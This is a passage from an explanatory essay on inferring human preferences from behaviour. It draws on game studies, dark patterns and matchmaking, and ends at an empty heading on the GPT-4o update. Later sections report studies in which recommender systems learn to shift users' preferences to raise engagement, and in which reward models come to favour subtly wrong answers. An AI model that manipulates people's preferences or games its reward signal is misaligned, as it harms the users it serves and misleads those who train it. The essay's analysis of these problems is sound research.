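Because the goal in chess is known, researchers can measure how often players miss a one-pawn advantage in each kind of position and with different amounts of time left. A learner with those measurements would use a β of 0.41 in the hard position from the opening example and correctly infer that the players want the whole pawn. It could then study casual games, where some people may prefer a wild attack to a safe win. This would work only if people make the same kinds of mistakes in both settings, which researchers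 would have to check. Inferring preferences outside games is harder still, because nothing like an endgame table exists to show which flight or career is the right choice.

The same problem arises when people compare AI answers, because the Bradley-Terry formula has no term for how hard a comparison is. Suppose 95% of annotators reject an answer that gets the capital of France wrong, but 60% prefer a proof with a subtle error because it is easier to read. A reward model trained on their choices will learn to favor the faulty proof, though every annotator wanted a correct one. Collecting ten times as many comparisons wouldn't fix this, but giving annotators more time or a program that checks each step might.

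## Habits, targets and stopping rules that a fixed reward misses

The chess studies measured mistakes within a game. Players also choose which styles to play and when to stop for the day, and these choices can depend on their history, such as what they have practiced, their best rating so far or the result of their last game. Most IRL methods leave this history out. They assume that a person has one fixed reward that depends on the current situation, and that the person weighs present and future rewards consistently.

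### Two games with opposite incentives

In *Change is Hard*, Chen, Bisberg and colleagues (2026) followed 4,830 people who had played at least 50 ranked matches each of *League of Legends* and *Teamfight Tactics*, both by Riot Games. *League of Legends* players choose a character before the match and can't switch, so they benefit from mastering a few characters. In *Teamfight Tactics*, players build a team from units that the game offers at random, so being able to change plans helps.

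The researchers measured flexibility by comparing each style's share of a player's matches, P_i, with the share of the player's favorite style, P_max:

F = 1 − (1/n) Σ (P_max − P_i)

*League* has n = 21 styles, based on roles such as tank and mage. Because the shares add up to 1, the formula simplifies to F = 1 − P_max + 1/n, so the score depends only on how often a player uses their most common style. Someone who splits their matches evenly between two styles scores 0.55, and so does someone who plays one style half the time and ten others the rest.

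| | *League of Legends* | *Teamfight Tactics* |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of flexibility on win rate (coefficient) | −0.009 | 0.035 |
| Win rate of a player one standard deviation more flexible | 0.2 points lower | 0.5 points higher |
| Matches needed for one extra loss or win | About 540 | About 200 |
| Variation in flexibility explained by the best model (R²) | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Rank of flexibility in the other game among the predictors | 2nd | 4th |

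The second and third rows follow from the study's coefficients and prediction errors. In both games, flexibility in the other game was a more important predictor than win rate, which ranked only 11th for *Teamfight Tactics*. Chen and colleagues conclude that players keep their tendencies even when a game rewards the opposite.

But the measured rewards were tiny. At the typical rate of play, 540 *League* matches take about 22 months, and luck alone would move the number of wins by about 12 in either direction. Players had no way of noticing such a small incentive, so we can't conclude that they resisted it.

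The true incentive may be larger, because Riot matches people with opponents of similar skill. A specialist who improves soon faces better opponents and goes back to winning about half the time, so the benefit would appear in the player's rank rather than their win rate. Top-ranked *League* players specialized more than lower-ranked ones, and top-ranked *Teamfight Tactics* players were more flexible. Ambitious players may have adapted to the game, or players whose habits already suited it may have risen to the top. Riot could find out which by offering a random group of players a large bonus for trying new styles.

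The evidence for consistency is also weaker than the R² values suggest. The models used many other features, such as the number of matches per day, so these values don't measure how closely flexibility in one game follows flexibility in the other. Chen and colleagues don't report that correlation, but their linear model for *League* explained only 2% of the variation. If that model included flexibility in *Teamfight Tactics*, as it seems to have done, the correlation can't be much above 0.15 (√0.02 is about 0.14). At that level, the more flexible of two people in one game would also be the more flexible in the other about 55% of the time. Win rate is also an easy predictor to beat, since matchmaking keeps almost everyone's close to 50%.

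### Habit or a taste for variety

Even a strong correlation wouldn't explain why people are consistent. Someone who always plays tanks may enjoy them, may choose them out of habit, or may not want to spend weeks learning something else. Chen and colleagues discuss routine and personality, but they had no survey data on players' motives.

The order of matches would help distinguish habit from a taste for variety. Suppose one player alternates between mage and tank for eight matches, while another plays four matches as a mage and then four as a tank. Both have a flexibility score of 0.55. Alternating fits a taste for variety, which makes a style less attractive just after someone has played it, while repeating a style fits habit, which makes it more attractive. Researchers would have to compare each choice with how often that player usually picks the style, because people who simply love mages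 also play them many times in a row.

Forced changes would be better evidence. *League* players request a first and a second choice of role, and the game doesn't always give them the first. If people who had to play a different role for a week kept choosing it afterwards, habit would be a plausible explanation. They might also have discovered that they like the role, so researchers would also need to ask them.

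A player who is still learning can look like one who loves variety. *Teamfight Tactics* replaces its units every few months, and someone who tries ten combinations in the first week after a change may be looking for one to keep. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that most earlier work on inferring rewards from imperfect people assumes that the way they choose stays fixed. The researchers instead study people who choose badly at first and then improve.

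If an observer knows only that a person's average shortfall shrinks toward zero, the observer can learn which option is best by assuming it is the one the person chose last. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to learn how much better that option is. They can recover the sizes of the rewards under the stronger assumption that the person makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that converge on the true rewards.

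### Stopping at a personal best

Chess ratings provide a clearer example of choices that depend on the past. The Free Internet Chess Server displays each player's current and best ratings. Anderson and Green (2018), in *Personal bests as reference points*, studied 133 million games by 70,000 of its players. They compared players who had just won a game and barely beaten their best rating with players who had just won but barely missed it. Those who had beaten it were 4.5 percentage points more likely to stop playing for at least an hour, a 20% increase. When the old record was less than 20 games old, the increase was only 9%.

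People seem to try harder when they are close to a personal record. Players rated just below their personal best won about 1 percentage point more often than the trend at lower ratings predicted. Anderson and Green can't tell whether these players concentrated more, chose overrated opponents or got help from a computer.

The server notifies players of a new best, and the notification might prompt them to take a break. But the chance of stopping also rose by 20% when players passed a multiple of 100, which the server apparently didn't announce. *Personal bests and gender* (2024) finds that personal bests also act as reference points in 22 million official games of classical chess, and that men and women behave very differently near their bests.

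Suppose Hugo has a rating of 1492 and a personal best of 1496. He plays opponents of equal strength, so each win adds 8 points and each loss subtracts 8.

| Game | Result | New rating | Best before the game | What Hugo does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win | 1500 | 1496 | Stops for the day |
| 2 | Win | 1508 | 1500 | Stops for the day |
| 3 | Loss | 1500 | 1508 | Plays on |
| 4 | Loss | 1492 | 1508 | Plays on |
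| 5 | Win | 1500 | 1508 | Plays on |

After both game 1 and game 5, Hugo has a rating of 1500 and has just won. If his reward depends only on his rating, playing on has the same value both times, and so does stopping. The Boltzmann formula must therefore give him the same chance of stopping each time. A learner using it would estimate that Hugo stops at 1500 a third of the time, and would treat the pattern as noise.

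Adding the personal best to the description of the situation solves this problem. In Anderson and Green's model, a rating x is worth x to the player if it is no higher than the record θ, and x + ε if it is higher. Let a be Hugo's enjoyment of another game, minus the effort. After game 1, stopping is worth 1500 + ε. If he plays on, he has an even chance of reaching 1508 and keeping the bonus or falling to 1492 and losing it, which is worth:

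½(1508 + ε) + ½(1492) + a = 1500 + ε/2 + a

So he plays on only if a is greater than ε/2. After game 5, neither result would take him above 1508, so the bonus doesn't matter and he plays on if a is greater than 0. With ε = 4 and a = 1, he stops after game 1 and continues after game 5. The next day his new best becomes the record to beat, which gives him a reason to come back.

Letting the reward depend on more than the current rating makes the set of possible rewards much larger. With 100 rating levels, a reward based on the current rating consists of 100 numbers. A reward based on the current rating and the personal best needs 5,050, because the best can be any level at or above the current one. Including the result of the last game doubles that to 10,100, and Hugo might also care about his best rating this month or about staying ahead of a friend.

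If the learner describes each situation by everything that has ever happened to the player, no situation occurs twice. A reward of 1 for whatever the player did next then fits all the data but predicts nothing about new situations. A reward machine instead tracks a few relevant events and changes the reward when they occur. But *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) notes that several different reward machines can make the same behavior optimal.

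### Stopping after a win or a loss

Only about one game in 750 in Anderson and Green's data produced a new personal best, so records can explain few decisions to stop. In *Call it a Day*, Avoyan, Khubulashvili and Mekerishvili (2020) studied whether the result of each game affects stopping, using 35.5 million games by 13,027 players on chess.com. They split each player's games into sessions and compared the last game of a session with those in the middle. If results didn't affect stopping, players would win last games about as often as middle ones.

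About 60% of players were loss-stoppers, who won a clearly smaller share of the last games of their sessions, and 25% were win-stoppers, who won a clearly larger share. When the researchers reclassified the same players using the next year's games, 81% of loss-stoppers and 67% of win-stoppers kept their type. The types also fit single-game sessions, which the classification hadn't used. Win-stoppers won these games at twice the rate of loss-stoppers.

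Avoyan and colleagues then estimated a model in which the value of another game depends on the last result:

U = u(y) + (1 − χ)·l

Here y is the player's rating, χ is 1 after a win and 0 after a loss, and l is how much a loss changes the value of playing again. The player compares continuing with an alternative whose value varies at random, such as dinner or a film. The estimates of l were −0.70 for loss-stoppers and 0.81 for win-stoppers. In this model, the chance of stopping after a loss is exp(−l) times the chance after a win at the same rating. Compared with a win, a loss therefore doubles the chance that a loss-stopper stops and more than halves the chance that a win-stopper does.

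These estimates describe behavior well, but l isn't necessarily a preference. Some loss-stoppers may find losing discouraging. Others may lose because they are tired and stop for the same reason, in which case the learner should include tiredness in the situation instead of the last result. Avoyan and colleagues say they take no position on the psychology. In a simulation, they gave loss-stoppers weaker opponents and win-stoppers stronger ones, and sessions became 5.44% longer. Whether players would welcome the extra games depends on why they stop.

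The last result can't replace the personal best, either. Hugo won both game 1 and game 5, so a model based on the last result would give him the same chance of stopping after each. Purohit and Srivastava (2026), in *A Metacognitive Appraisal of Quitting in Chess*, argue that popular models of stopping also don't fully capture how quitting differs from merely stopping.

Economists call preferences like these time nonseparable, meaning that the value of one game depends on what came before it. Avoyan, Khubulashvili and Mekerishvili (2025) use the term in the published version of their study, *Behavioral Market Design for Online Gaming Platforms*. Their approach belongs to the family of dynamic discrete choice models, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses together with IRL.

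### Plans that people abandon

People can also change their minds while their reward stays the same. Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of γ^t. Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. A person who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but take the $100 when the 30th day comes, a kind of reversal that only exponential discounting rules out.

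*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which joining a gym is worth −1, a workout −16 and the later benefits 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 in advance, so it looks worthwhile. After joining, the workout is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Planners with the same reward and discounting can therefore behave differently. A naive planner joins but never exercises, a sophisticated one foresees this and doesn't join, and a resolute one joins and exercises.

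In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a learner that allows for inconsistent planning, false beliefs and ordinary noise. In one test, a person ate at a donut store twice and at a vegetarian cafe once, when they took a longer route that avoided a donut store. The learner assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the cafe, whereas a version without inconsistent planning inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe.

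Both figures are fairly close to 50%, but comparing them shows how much one detour can affect the inference of a learner that allows for temptation. The human judges were also guessing, so their answers don't prove the learner right. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than other people's guesses.

More observations may not reveal someone's rewards, even to an observer who knows exactly how that person discounts. Suppose Iris and Jon both give tomorrow's rewards half the weight of today's. At midnight, another game is worth 5 to Iris, and a good night's sleep would be worth 8 to her tomorrow, which counts as 4 now. For Jon, the game is worth 1 and the sleep nothing. Both value the game at 1 more than sleep, so the Boltzmann formula gives them the same chance of playing on. But a planner who gave tomorrow 90% of today's weight would send Iris to bed, because 7.2 is more than 5,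 and let Jon play.

Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is almost universal in settings of limited length. Whatever the person's true reward, some other reward produces the same behavior but leads to different advice, unless the person and the adviser give the next step the same relative weight. The proof doesn't establish how plausible the other reward is, and a learner with good background knowledge might dismiss that reward.

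Choices made in advance can help tell Iris and Jon apart. Three days ahead, with k = 1, the game is worth 5/4 to Iris and the sleep 8/5, so she would choose the sleep, while Jon would still choose the game. Offering both of them a way to block late games in advance could reveal this difference. It would work only if Iris expects to be tempted, because if she is naive, she won't see any need for a block.

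An AI assistant that manages Iris's devices may get conflicting evidence about what she wants. On Monday she asks it to block games after midnight on Thursday, and at midnight on Thursday she asks it to remove the block. A learner that assumes consistent discounting has to treat one request as noise or conclude that something about her situation has changed. She may be giving in to temptation, or she may have learned that she has Friday off. The assistant would do better to ask her which it is than to average the two requests.

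## When the game's design produces the behavior

Whether Iris keeps playing after midnight also depends on the game's design. If the next round starts automatically after ten seconds, she has to act to stop, whereas if the game returns to a menu, she has to act to continue. Her preferences may be the same in both versions, but the logs will differ.

Suppose the log of the odds that a player starts another round is u + d, where u is how much the player wants another round compared with stopping, and d is the push from the game's design.

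| Design | How often Iris plays on | u + d |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 73% | 1.0 |
| Menu | 38% | −0.5 |

The Boltzmann formula has no term for d, so a learner trained only on the countdown version attributes the whole 1.0 to Iris's preferences and infers that she would rather play than sleep. It also predicts that she will play on 73% of the time in the menu version. Training on both versions would reveal that the countdown's push is 1.5 greater than the menu's. It wouldn't reveal u, because adding 1 to u and subtracting 1 from both pushes leaves every prediction the same. Nor can u be found by assuming that the menu's push is zero, since the menu is also a design and may have a push of its own.

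If the countdown pushed everyone equally, the learner could still rank players correctly by how much they want to play. But some people probably find a countdown much harder to resist than others do, and the learner would wrongly rank them as the keenest players.

### Wanting to play without enjoying it

In the puzzle game *Candy Crush*, players have a fixed number of moves to finish each level. Players who run out see a message saying so, and those who almost succeeded also see how close they came, for example that they needed only two more jellies.

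Larche, Musielak and Dixon (2016), in *The Candy Crush Sweet Tooth*, studied how players react to these near misses. The ratings come from 57 students who played eight or nine games each, on levels somewhat below their personal best so that they would see a mix of results. After each game, they rated their frustration and their urge to keep playing. These average differences follow from the study's test statistics:

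| Near misses compared with | Frustration (1–7) | Urge to continue (2–14) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear losses | 0.2 higher | 0.4 higher |
| Wins | 2.2 higher | 0.2 higher |

Larche and colleagues write in their abstract that near misses produced the strongest urge of any outcome, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference in urge between near misses and clear losses is only borderline statistically significant, and the difference between near misses and wins could easily be due to chance. They also didn't measure whether anyone played for longer. Because they used the real game, they couldn't separate the effect of the message from the effect of playing a close game, which would require showing the message after only some of the near misses.

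Players were far more frustrated after a near miss than after a win, yet their urge to continue was about the same. Neuroscientists such as Kent Berridge, whose work Larche and colleagues cite, distinguish wanting, the pull toward doing something, from liking, the pleasure of it. The two usually go together, but a near miss may leave a player wanting another game they won't particularly enjoy.

Gambling research provides more evidence for this. *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour* cites studies in which near misses on slot machines made people gamble longer. In a simulated slot machine task, near misses also activated a brain area associated with reward, although participants rated them as unpleasant.

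Not every study finds this effect. In the first experiment of *Reinforcing Small Wins and Frustrating Near-Misses*, near misses on scratch cards raised frustration but not the urge to continue, possibly because participants gave their ratings after a delay. In *Near Miss in a Video Game*, 40 people felt more bored and less excited after losing narrowly than after winning by a large margin. That result is consistent with people not liking narrow losses much, but it doesn't show whether a narrow loss increases the desire to play more than a heavy loss does.

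A log records only that the player started another game. If a designer adjusted the levels to produce more near misses, people might play more while enjoying it less, and a learner that infers value from play would count the change as an improvement. The game can also make money from the urge to keep playing. Players who fail several times normally have to wait about 30 minutes or pay to continue, and Larche and colleagues suggest that a near miss just before the wait may lead some people to pay. They removed the wait from their study, so they couldn't test this.

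### Purchases that players didn't intend

Players who start another game after a near miss at least mean to start it. A purchase may not show even that much.

In December 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. The agency alleged that Epic had used dark patterns, which are designs that trick people into choices they don't intend. The game's buttons were confusing and inconsistent, so players could incur a charge with a single press. Children could also buy things without a parent's consent. The final order required Epic to pay $245 million for refunds and banned it from charging people through dark patterns. The agency later announced refunds of more than $72 million.

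The settlement doesn't establish how many purchases were unintended, but even a low rate of accidental purchases can make a purchase log misleading. Suppose a shop sells a dragon costume and a knight costume. Many people look at the dragon costume, but few want it. Fewer people look at the knight costume, but many of them want it. Suppose also that 5% of the people who look at a costume and don't want it buy it by accident.

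| | Dragon | Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Players who look at it | 1,000 | 200 |
| Intended purchases | 20 | 40 |
| Accidental purchases | 49 | 8 |
| Purchases in the log | 69 | 48 |

The log overstates demand for both costumes and ranks them in the wrong order, so a company that used it to plan new costumes would make more dragon costumes.

The usual way of allowing for noise, the Boltzmann formula, doesn't solve this problem. It assumes that people make a mistake less often the more they lose by it, but a player can buy a $20 hat by accident just as easily as a $5 one. If 5% of players accidentally bought each hat, a learner that took account of prices would infer that the $20 hat was worth $15 more to them, even if nobody wanted either.

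Complaints would normally help identify purchases people didn't want. But according to the FTC, Epic locked the accounts of people who disputed charges with their credit card company, which cut them off from things they had already paid for. Anyone who knew this had a reason not to dispute a charge. A low number of disputes would then look like satisfaction, even though it partly reflected the risk of losing an account.

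### Choosing opponents to keep people playing

Players can notice an unwanted charge, but they can't easily tell why a game gave them a particular opponent. Most matchmaking systems try to pair players of similar skill. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) proposed pairing them so that as many as possible keep playing. Several of the researchers worked for the publisher Electronic Arts (EA).

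They started from data on one of EA's games, which show how often players stopped for at least a week after different sequences of results:

| Last three matches | Players who stopped |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | About 2.7% |
| Three wins | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Three losses | 5.1% |

For each possible pair of waiting players, the algorithm uses their skill ratings to predict the result. It then estimates how likely each of them is to leave after a win, loss or draw, given their recent matches. The total risk for players i and j is:

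risk(i, j) = Σ P(o) × (c_i(o) + c_j(o))

The sum runs over the possible results o. P(o) is the probability of a result, and c_i(o) is the chance that player i leaves after it. The algorithm then pairs everyone in the pool to minimize the total risk.

Suppose Kim has just lost two matches and Leo has just won two. If Kim wins, their combined risk is 2.7% + 4.9% = 7.6%. If Leo wins, it is 5.1% + 3.7% = 8.8%. Ignoring draws, a fair match between them has an average combined risk of 8.2%. If Leo is weaker and Kim has an 80% chance of winning, the average falls to about 7.8%. The algorithm therefore selects the unfair match, unless doing so raises the risk in the other pairings by more than it lowers the risk in this one.

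Matching players with easier opponents keeps them playing only if losing makes them leave. If tiredness causes both the losing and the leaving, as it may for some chess players who stop after a loss, an easier opponent wouldn't stop them from leaving.

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation based on 36.9 million real matches, this time counting players as lost if they didn't play again within eight hours. In pools of 500 players, it kept an average of 261.2 playing, compared with 259.2 for skill-based pairing and 259.7 for random pairing. In pools of 100, it kept slightly fewer than skill-based pairing did. On average, it kept 0.7% more players than skill-based pairing, which the researchers calculate would compound to 15% over 20 rounds.

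These results are weak evidence about real players, because the algorithm chose the pairs using the same model that the simulation used to determine who left. If the model was wrong about why people leave, the simulation would be wrong in the same way.

Chen and colleagues also point out that a company could give the system a goal other than keeping people playing, such as increasing their spending. In either case, the system would affect the evidence about what players like. If Kim comes back after an easy win, her return suggests that she enjoys the game, but the log doesn't show that the system chose her opponent to bring her back.

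### Complaints and return rates in Call of Duty

Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) describes an experiment that the company ran in early 2024 in its shooter *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III*. For half of the players in North America, the company loosened, but did not remove, the rules that group people of similar skill. The other half kept the standard rules.

After a month, Activision divided the players into ten groups by skill. With looser matching, fewer players in the lower nine groups came back within 14 days, while more of the top tenth did. Players in most groups also quit mid-match more often, and only the top tenth quit clearly less. One-sided matches became more common for everyone.

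Many players had been asking for this change. According to PC Gamer, they argued that skill-based matching makes matches too similar, and that they would rather dominate some matches and lose others badly. The players in the experiment didn't know it was taking place, so their return rates, unlike the complaints, weren't a judgment of the policy.

Both kinds of evidence could be accurate if they come from different people. The best players gained from looser matching, and if they complain the most, their complaints accurately reflect what they want. Players may also misjudge how the change would affect them. Someone who asks for more varied matches may be picturing the ones they would dominate, but a below-average player would mostly face stronger opponents.

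A third possibility is that return rates don't measure what players value. Activision acknowledges that it has no direct measure of fun and relies on signs such as continued play, quitting and surveys. It reports that players say they have less fun when quitting and one-sided matches are more common. This supports its interpretation, but a change that reduces quitting doesn't necessarily increase fun. For example, a harsh penalty for leaving a match would keep people in matches they hated.

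Activision also has a commercial interest in this interpretation. It needs many players, and it designed, analyzed and published the experiment itself. Random assignment makes the results good evidence that matchmaking changed whether people came back, but the results can't show whether coming back was good for them. In the diary study by Ballou and colleagues, satisfaction had almost no relationship with play the next day.

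In another test, Activision tightened skill matching and 90% of players quit less often, but the change hurt the best players and the company decided not to adopt it.

Activision predicted that removing skill from matchmaking completely would drive away many players within a few months, but in October 2025 it began to move in that direction. PC Gamer reported that a test version of the next game, *Black Ops 7*, had added a playlist with much looser skill matching. The developer, Treyarch, then announced that matchmaking with "minimal skill consideration" would be the default at launch, according to a statement published by GamingTrend. In July 2026, Activision changed the system again, using older games in the series as its model, according to GamesRadar+'s *Activision admits Call of Duty matchmaking used to be better*.

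Kicevski (2026), in *Call of Duty*, reports that the next game, *Modern Warfare 4*, opened in October 2026 without a separate playlist for open matchmaking. Players again complained about skill-based matching. Webb (2026), in *Modern Warfare 4 Multiplayer Chief Addresses Matchmaking Backlash*, quotes the head of multiplayer at Infinity Ward, the game's developer, as saying of matchmaking, "I don't know if there's perfecting it."

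It is tempting to compare the two launches. The Chinese games site 3DM (2026) cites figures from the market research firm Circana on the share of active US players who played each game at launch:

| | *Black Ops 7* | *Modern Warfare 4* |
|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 5 | 23% | 19% |
| Xbox | 29% | 17% |
| Steam | 1.5% | 4.2% |

These figures don't show which policy players prefer. *Black Ops 7* was available at launch through Game Pass, Microsoft's subscription service, which probably raised its share on Xbox. The games also differ in many other ways, and at launch few people have played long enough for matchmaking to drive them away. Another randomized experiment would be much more informative, especially with a longer follow-up and a survey on whether players were glad to have come back.

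### When the model learns from its own influence

Companies usually retrain their models on new data, including behavior that the models helped to produce. A model estimates what players want, the company changes the game to fit the estimate, players respond to the changed game, and their responses become the next training data.

Suppose a game has a racing mode and a dueling mode, and x is the log of the odds that a player chooses racing. Each month, the menu promotes racing with a push equal to k times the previous month's x. With u again standing for the players' own preference:

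x_new = u + k·x_old

If k is between 0 and 1, x settles at u/(1 − k). For example, if u = 0.1, players would choose racing about 52% of the time without any promotion, but with k = 0.8, x rises to 0.5 and they choose it 62% of the time. A model that ignores the menu then overestimates their preference for racing by a factor of five. If k is 1 or more, x keeps growing and almost everyone ends up racing. The company could break this loop by showing a small random group of players a menu that doesn't depend on past choices.

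In this example, the menu changes what players do but not what they like. If people come to prefer racing because they have practiced it, u changes too. A learner may then correctly infer what players want now, but the system helped create that preference.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in software that chooses what content to show people. The simulated users' tastes drifted toward whatever they expected the system to show them. Users with certain tastes were more predictable, so a system could get more engagement by moving people toward those tastes.

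The researchers compared systems that maximized immediate engagement with systems that maximized engagement over a longer period. They also trained a system to take account of two other sets of preferences, those that users had at the start and those they would have developed if the system had shown them random content. The table shows how well the content each system provided suited each set of preferences:

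| System | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term engagement | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Long-term, all three preferences | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 |

The long-term system looks best when judged only by users' current preferences, but those users would have disliked much of its content when they started. Considering all three sets of preferences reduced engagement by about 30% and largely solved this problem.

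The simulation shows that such a system can learn how to change people's preferences without anyone instructing it to, but not how often this happens to real people. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which influencing users would increase the system's reward, and they acknowledge that real preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

### Which preferences should count

If a system can change what someone wants, its designer has to decide which of that person's preferences to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure is worth −100 to him and each later one +100. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur therefore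 gets a higher total by converting him, if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues formally compare eight possible goals for such a system, including these four:

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | The system makes him easier to please |
| Bob's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if he ends up approving |
| Bob's at the start | The system keeps serving his old views after he changes his mind |
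| That of every Bob he could become | The system may have to do nothing |

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, satisfying his starting preferences means keeping him a conspiracy theorist. Retraining the system later might not help, because he would still ask for conspiracy theories. The last goal allows an action only if every possible version of Bob would be at least as well off as if the system did nothing. This avoids harmful influence, but it may also rule out useful influence, such as a teacher's. Each of the eight goals either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious, and Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no simple solution.

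Several of these comparisons depend on knowing what would happen if the system did nothing. Critics can object that no environment is neutral. In a game, a matchmaker has to give each player some opponent, and a shop has to put the buy button somewhere. Random choices aren't neutral either. If nine out of ten games in a catalog are about racing, people shown random games will mostly see racing games. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction can be hard to define in practice, and say that designers should then be especially careful about influencing people.

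The objection is correct, but some logs are still better evidence than others. A purchase that the player had to confirm, and could easily have returned, is better evidence of demand than one made by pressing a confusing button. Researchers can also measure how much behavior differs between two designs without deciding that either is neutral. They can then tell players about the effect and ask which design they would choose. The answers would depend partly on how the question was asked, but they would at least be about the design's influence.

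Most IRL methods also assume a fixed reward, so they can't account for the system's own influence on what people want. Suppose an AI assistant ends every answer by offering to do one more thing, and users often accept. A learner that takes each acceptance as a sign of value would make more offers, and users might come to expect them. The developer could measure how many of the extra requests depend on the offer by leaving it out of a random share of conversations, but would still need to ask users whether the extra help was worth their time.

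## What carries over to AI systems trained on human choices and reactions

AI developers use several kinds of evidence to learn what people want. They pay annotators to compare answers, invite users to rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and record what users do, such as coming back the next day, editing AI-written code or abandoning a chat.

| | Annotators' comparisons | Users' ratings | Users' behavior |
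|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the data | People paid to judge | Users who choose to rate | Everyone who uses the product |
| Options on record | Both answers | Usually one answer | Often unclear |
| Do they live with the result? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Closest equivalent in games | Comparing two levels for a researcher | Survey answers | Telemetry |

Users' behavior most resembles game telemetry and has the same gaps. For example, someone who closes a chat after one answer may have found what they needed or given up.

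The analogy with players doesn't hold for annotators, who don't have to use what they choose. A player who chooses a level has to play it, but an annotator who picks the better of two recipes doesn't have to cook it and may never learn that it calls for far too much salt. The annotator's choice is therefore closer to a stated preference than a revealed one. An advantage is that annotators' judgment isn't distorted by a habit of using the product. Users have a stake in the answers they rate, but they often rate them before they know whether the advice worked.

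### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A party guest who empties a bowl of chips may want more, or may wish the host would take the bowl away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of people who scroll through posts online. Each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to the current post, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. In the model, the value of a visit is what the reflective self gets out of it.

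After each post, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Until it has had enough, each post is worth v on average, and the time spent on it would have been worth W elsewhere. But there is also a probability p that a post hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next one whether or not the reflective self wants to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness." If the user visits at all, the expected number of posts and the expected value of the visit are:

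posts = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the posts the user wanted to see, and the second covers the extra ones. Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The user wants to see five posts on average and gains 1 from each. They lose 1 on every extra post, because they get nothing from it and could have been doing something else.

The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish. In the last column, the content also gets better, with v = 2 + p.

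| p | Posts per visit | Value if only moreishness rises | Value if quality rises too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 5.75 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 5 |

In the third column, engagement almost doubles while value falls by 80%. If p rises above 5/6, a visit has negative net value, so the reflective self stops visiting. The platform would see sessions grow longer and then lose the user without warning. In the last column, engagement and value rise together at first and then diverge.

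A platform can't tell from session length which column it is in. An increase from five posts to eight could also come from content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer. With p = 0 and q = 0.875, the user would see eight posts and get a value of 8 instead of 2. So even a platform that cared only about its users could harm them by treating longer sessions as a sign of satisfaction.

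The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count, a judgment that can't be inferred from behavior. It also assumes that the reflective self decides whether to visit and correctly predicts how the visit will go. If so, a return visit shows that the user expects some benefit, but not how much, since someone who gets a benefit of 5 from each visit and someone who gets 1 will both keep coming back. If people open the app out of habit, a return visit shows even less.

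### Engagement and stated preference on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with stated preference on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown them, and the ten newest from accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Participants saw both sets in mixed order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

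| Algorithm's tweets compared with the newest tweets | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 higher |
| Hostility toward the other political side | 0.24 higher |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | 0.06 higher |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | 0.18 lower |

Twitter's own experiments found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Compared with a plain list of new tweets, users liked its choices only slightly more overall and its political choices slightly less. A ranking can therefore increase use while giving people almost no more of what they say they want.

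Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's timeline, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets greatly reduced this hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

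The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A platform with millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The study captured a single moment, so it doesn't show what either kind of ranking would do to people over months.

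### The GPT-4o update

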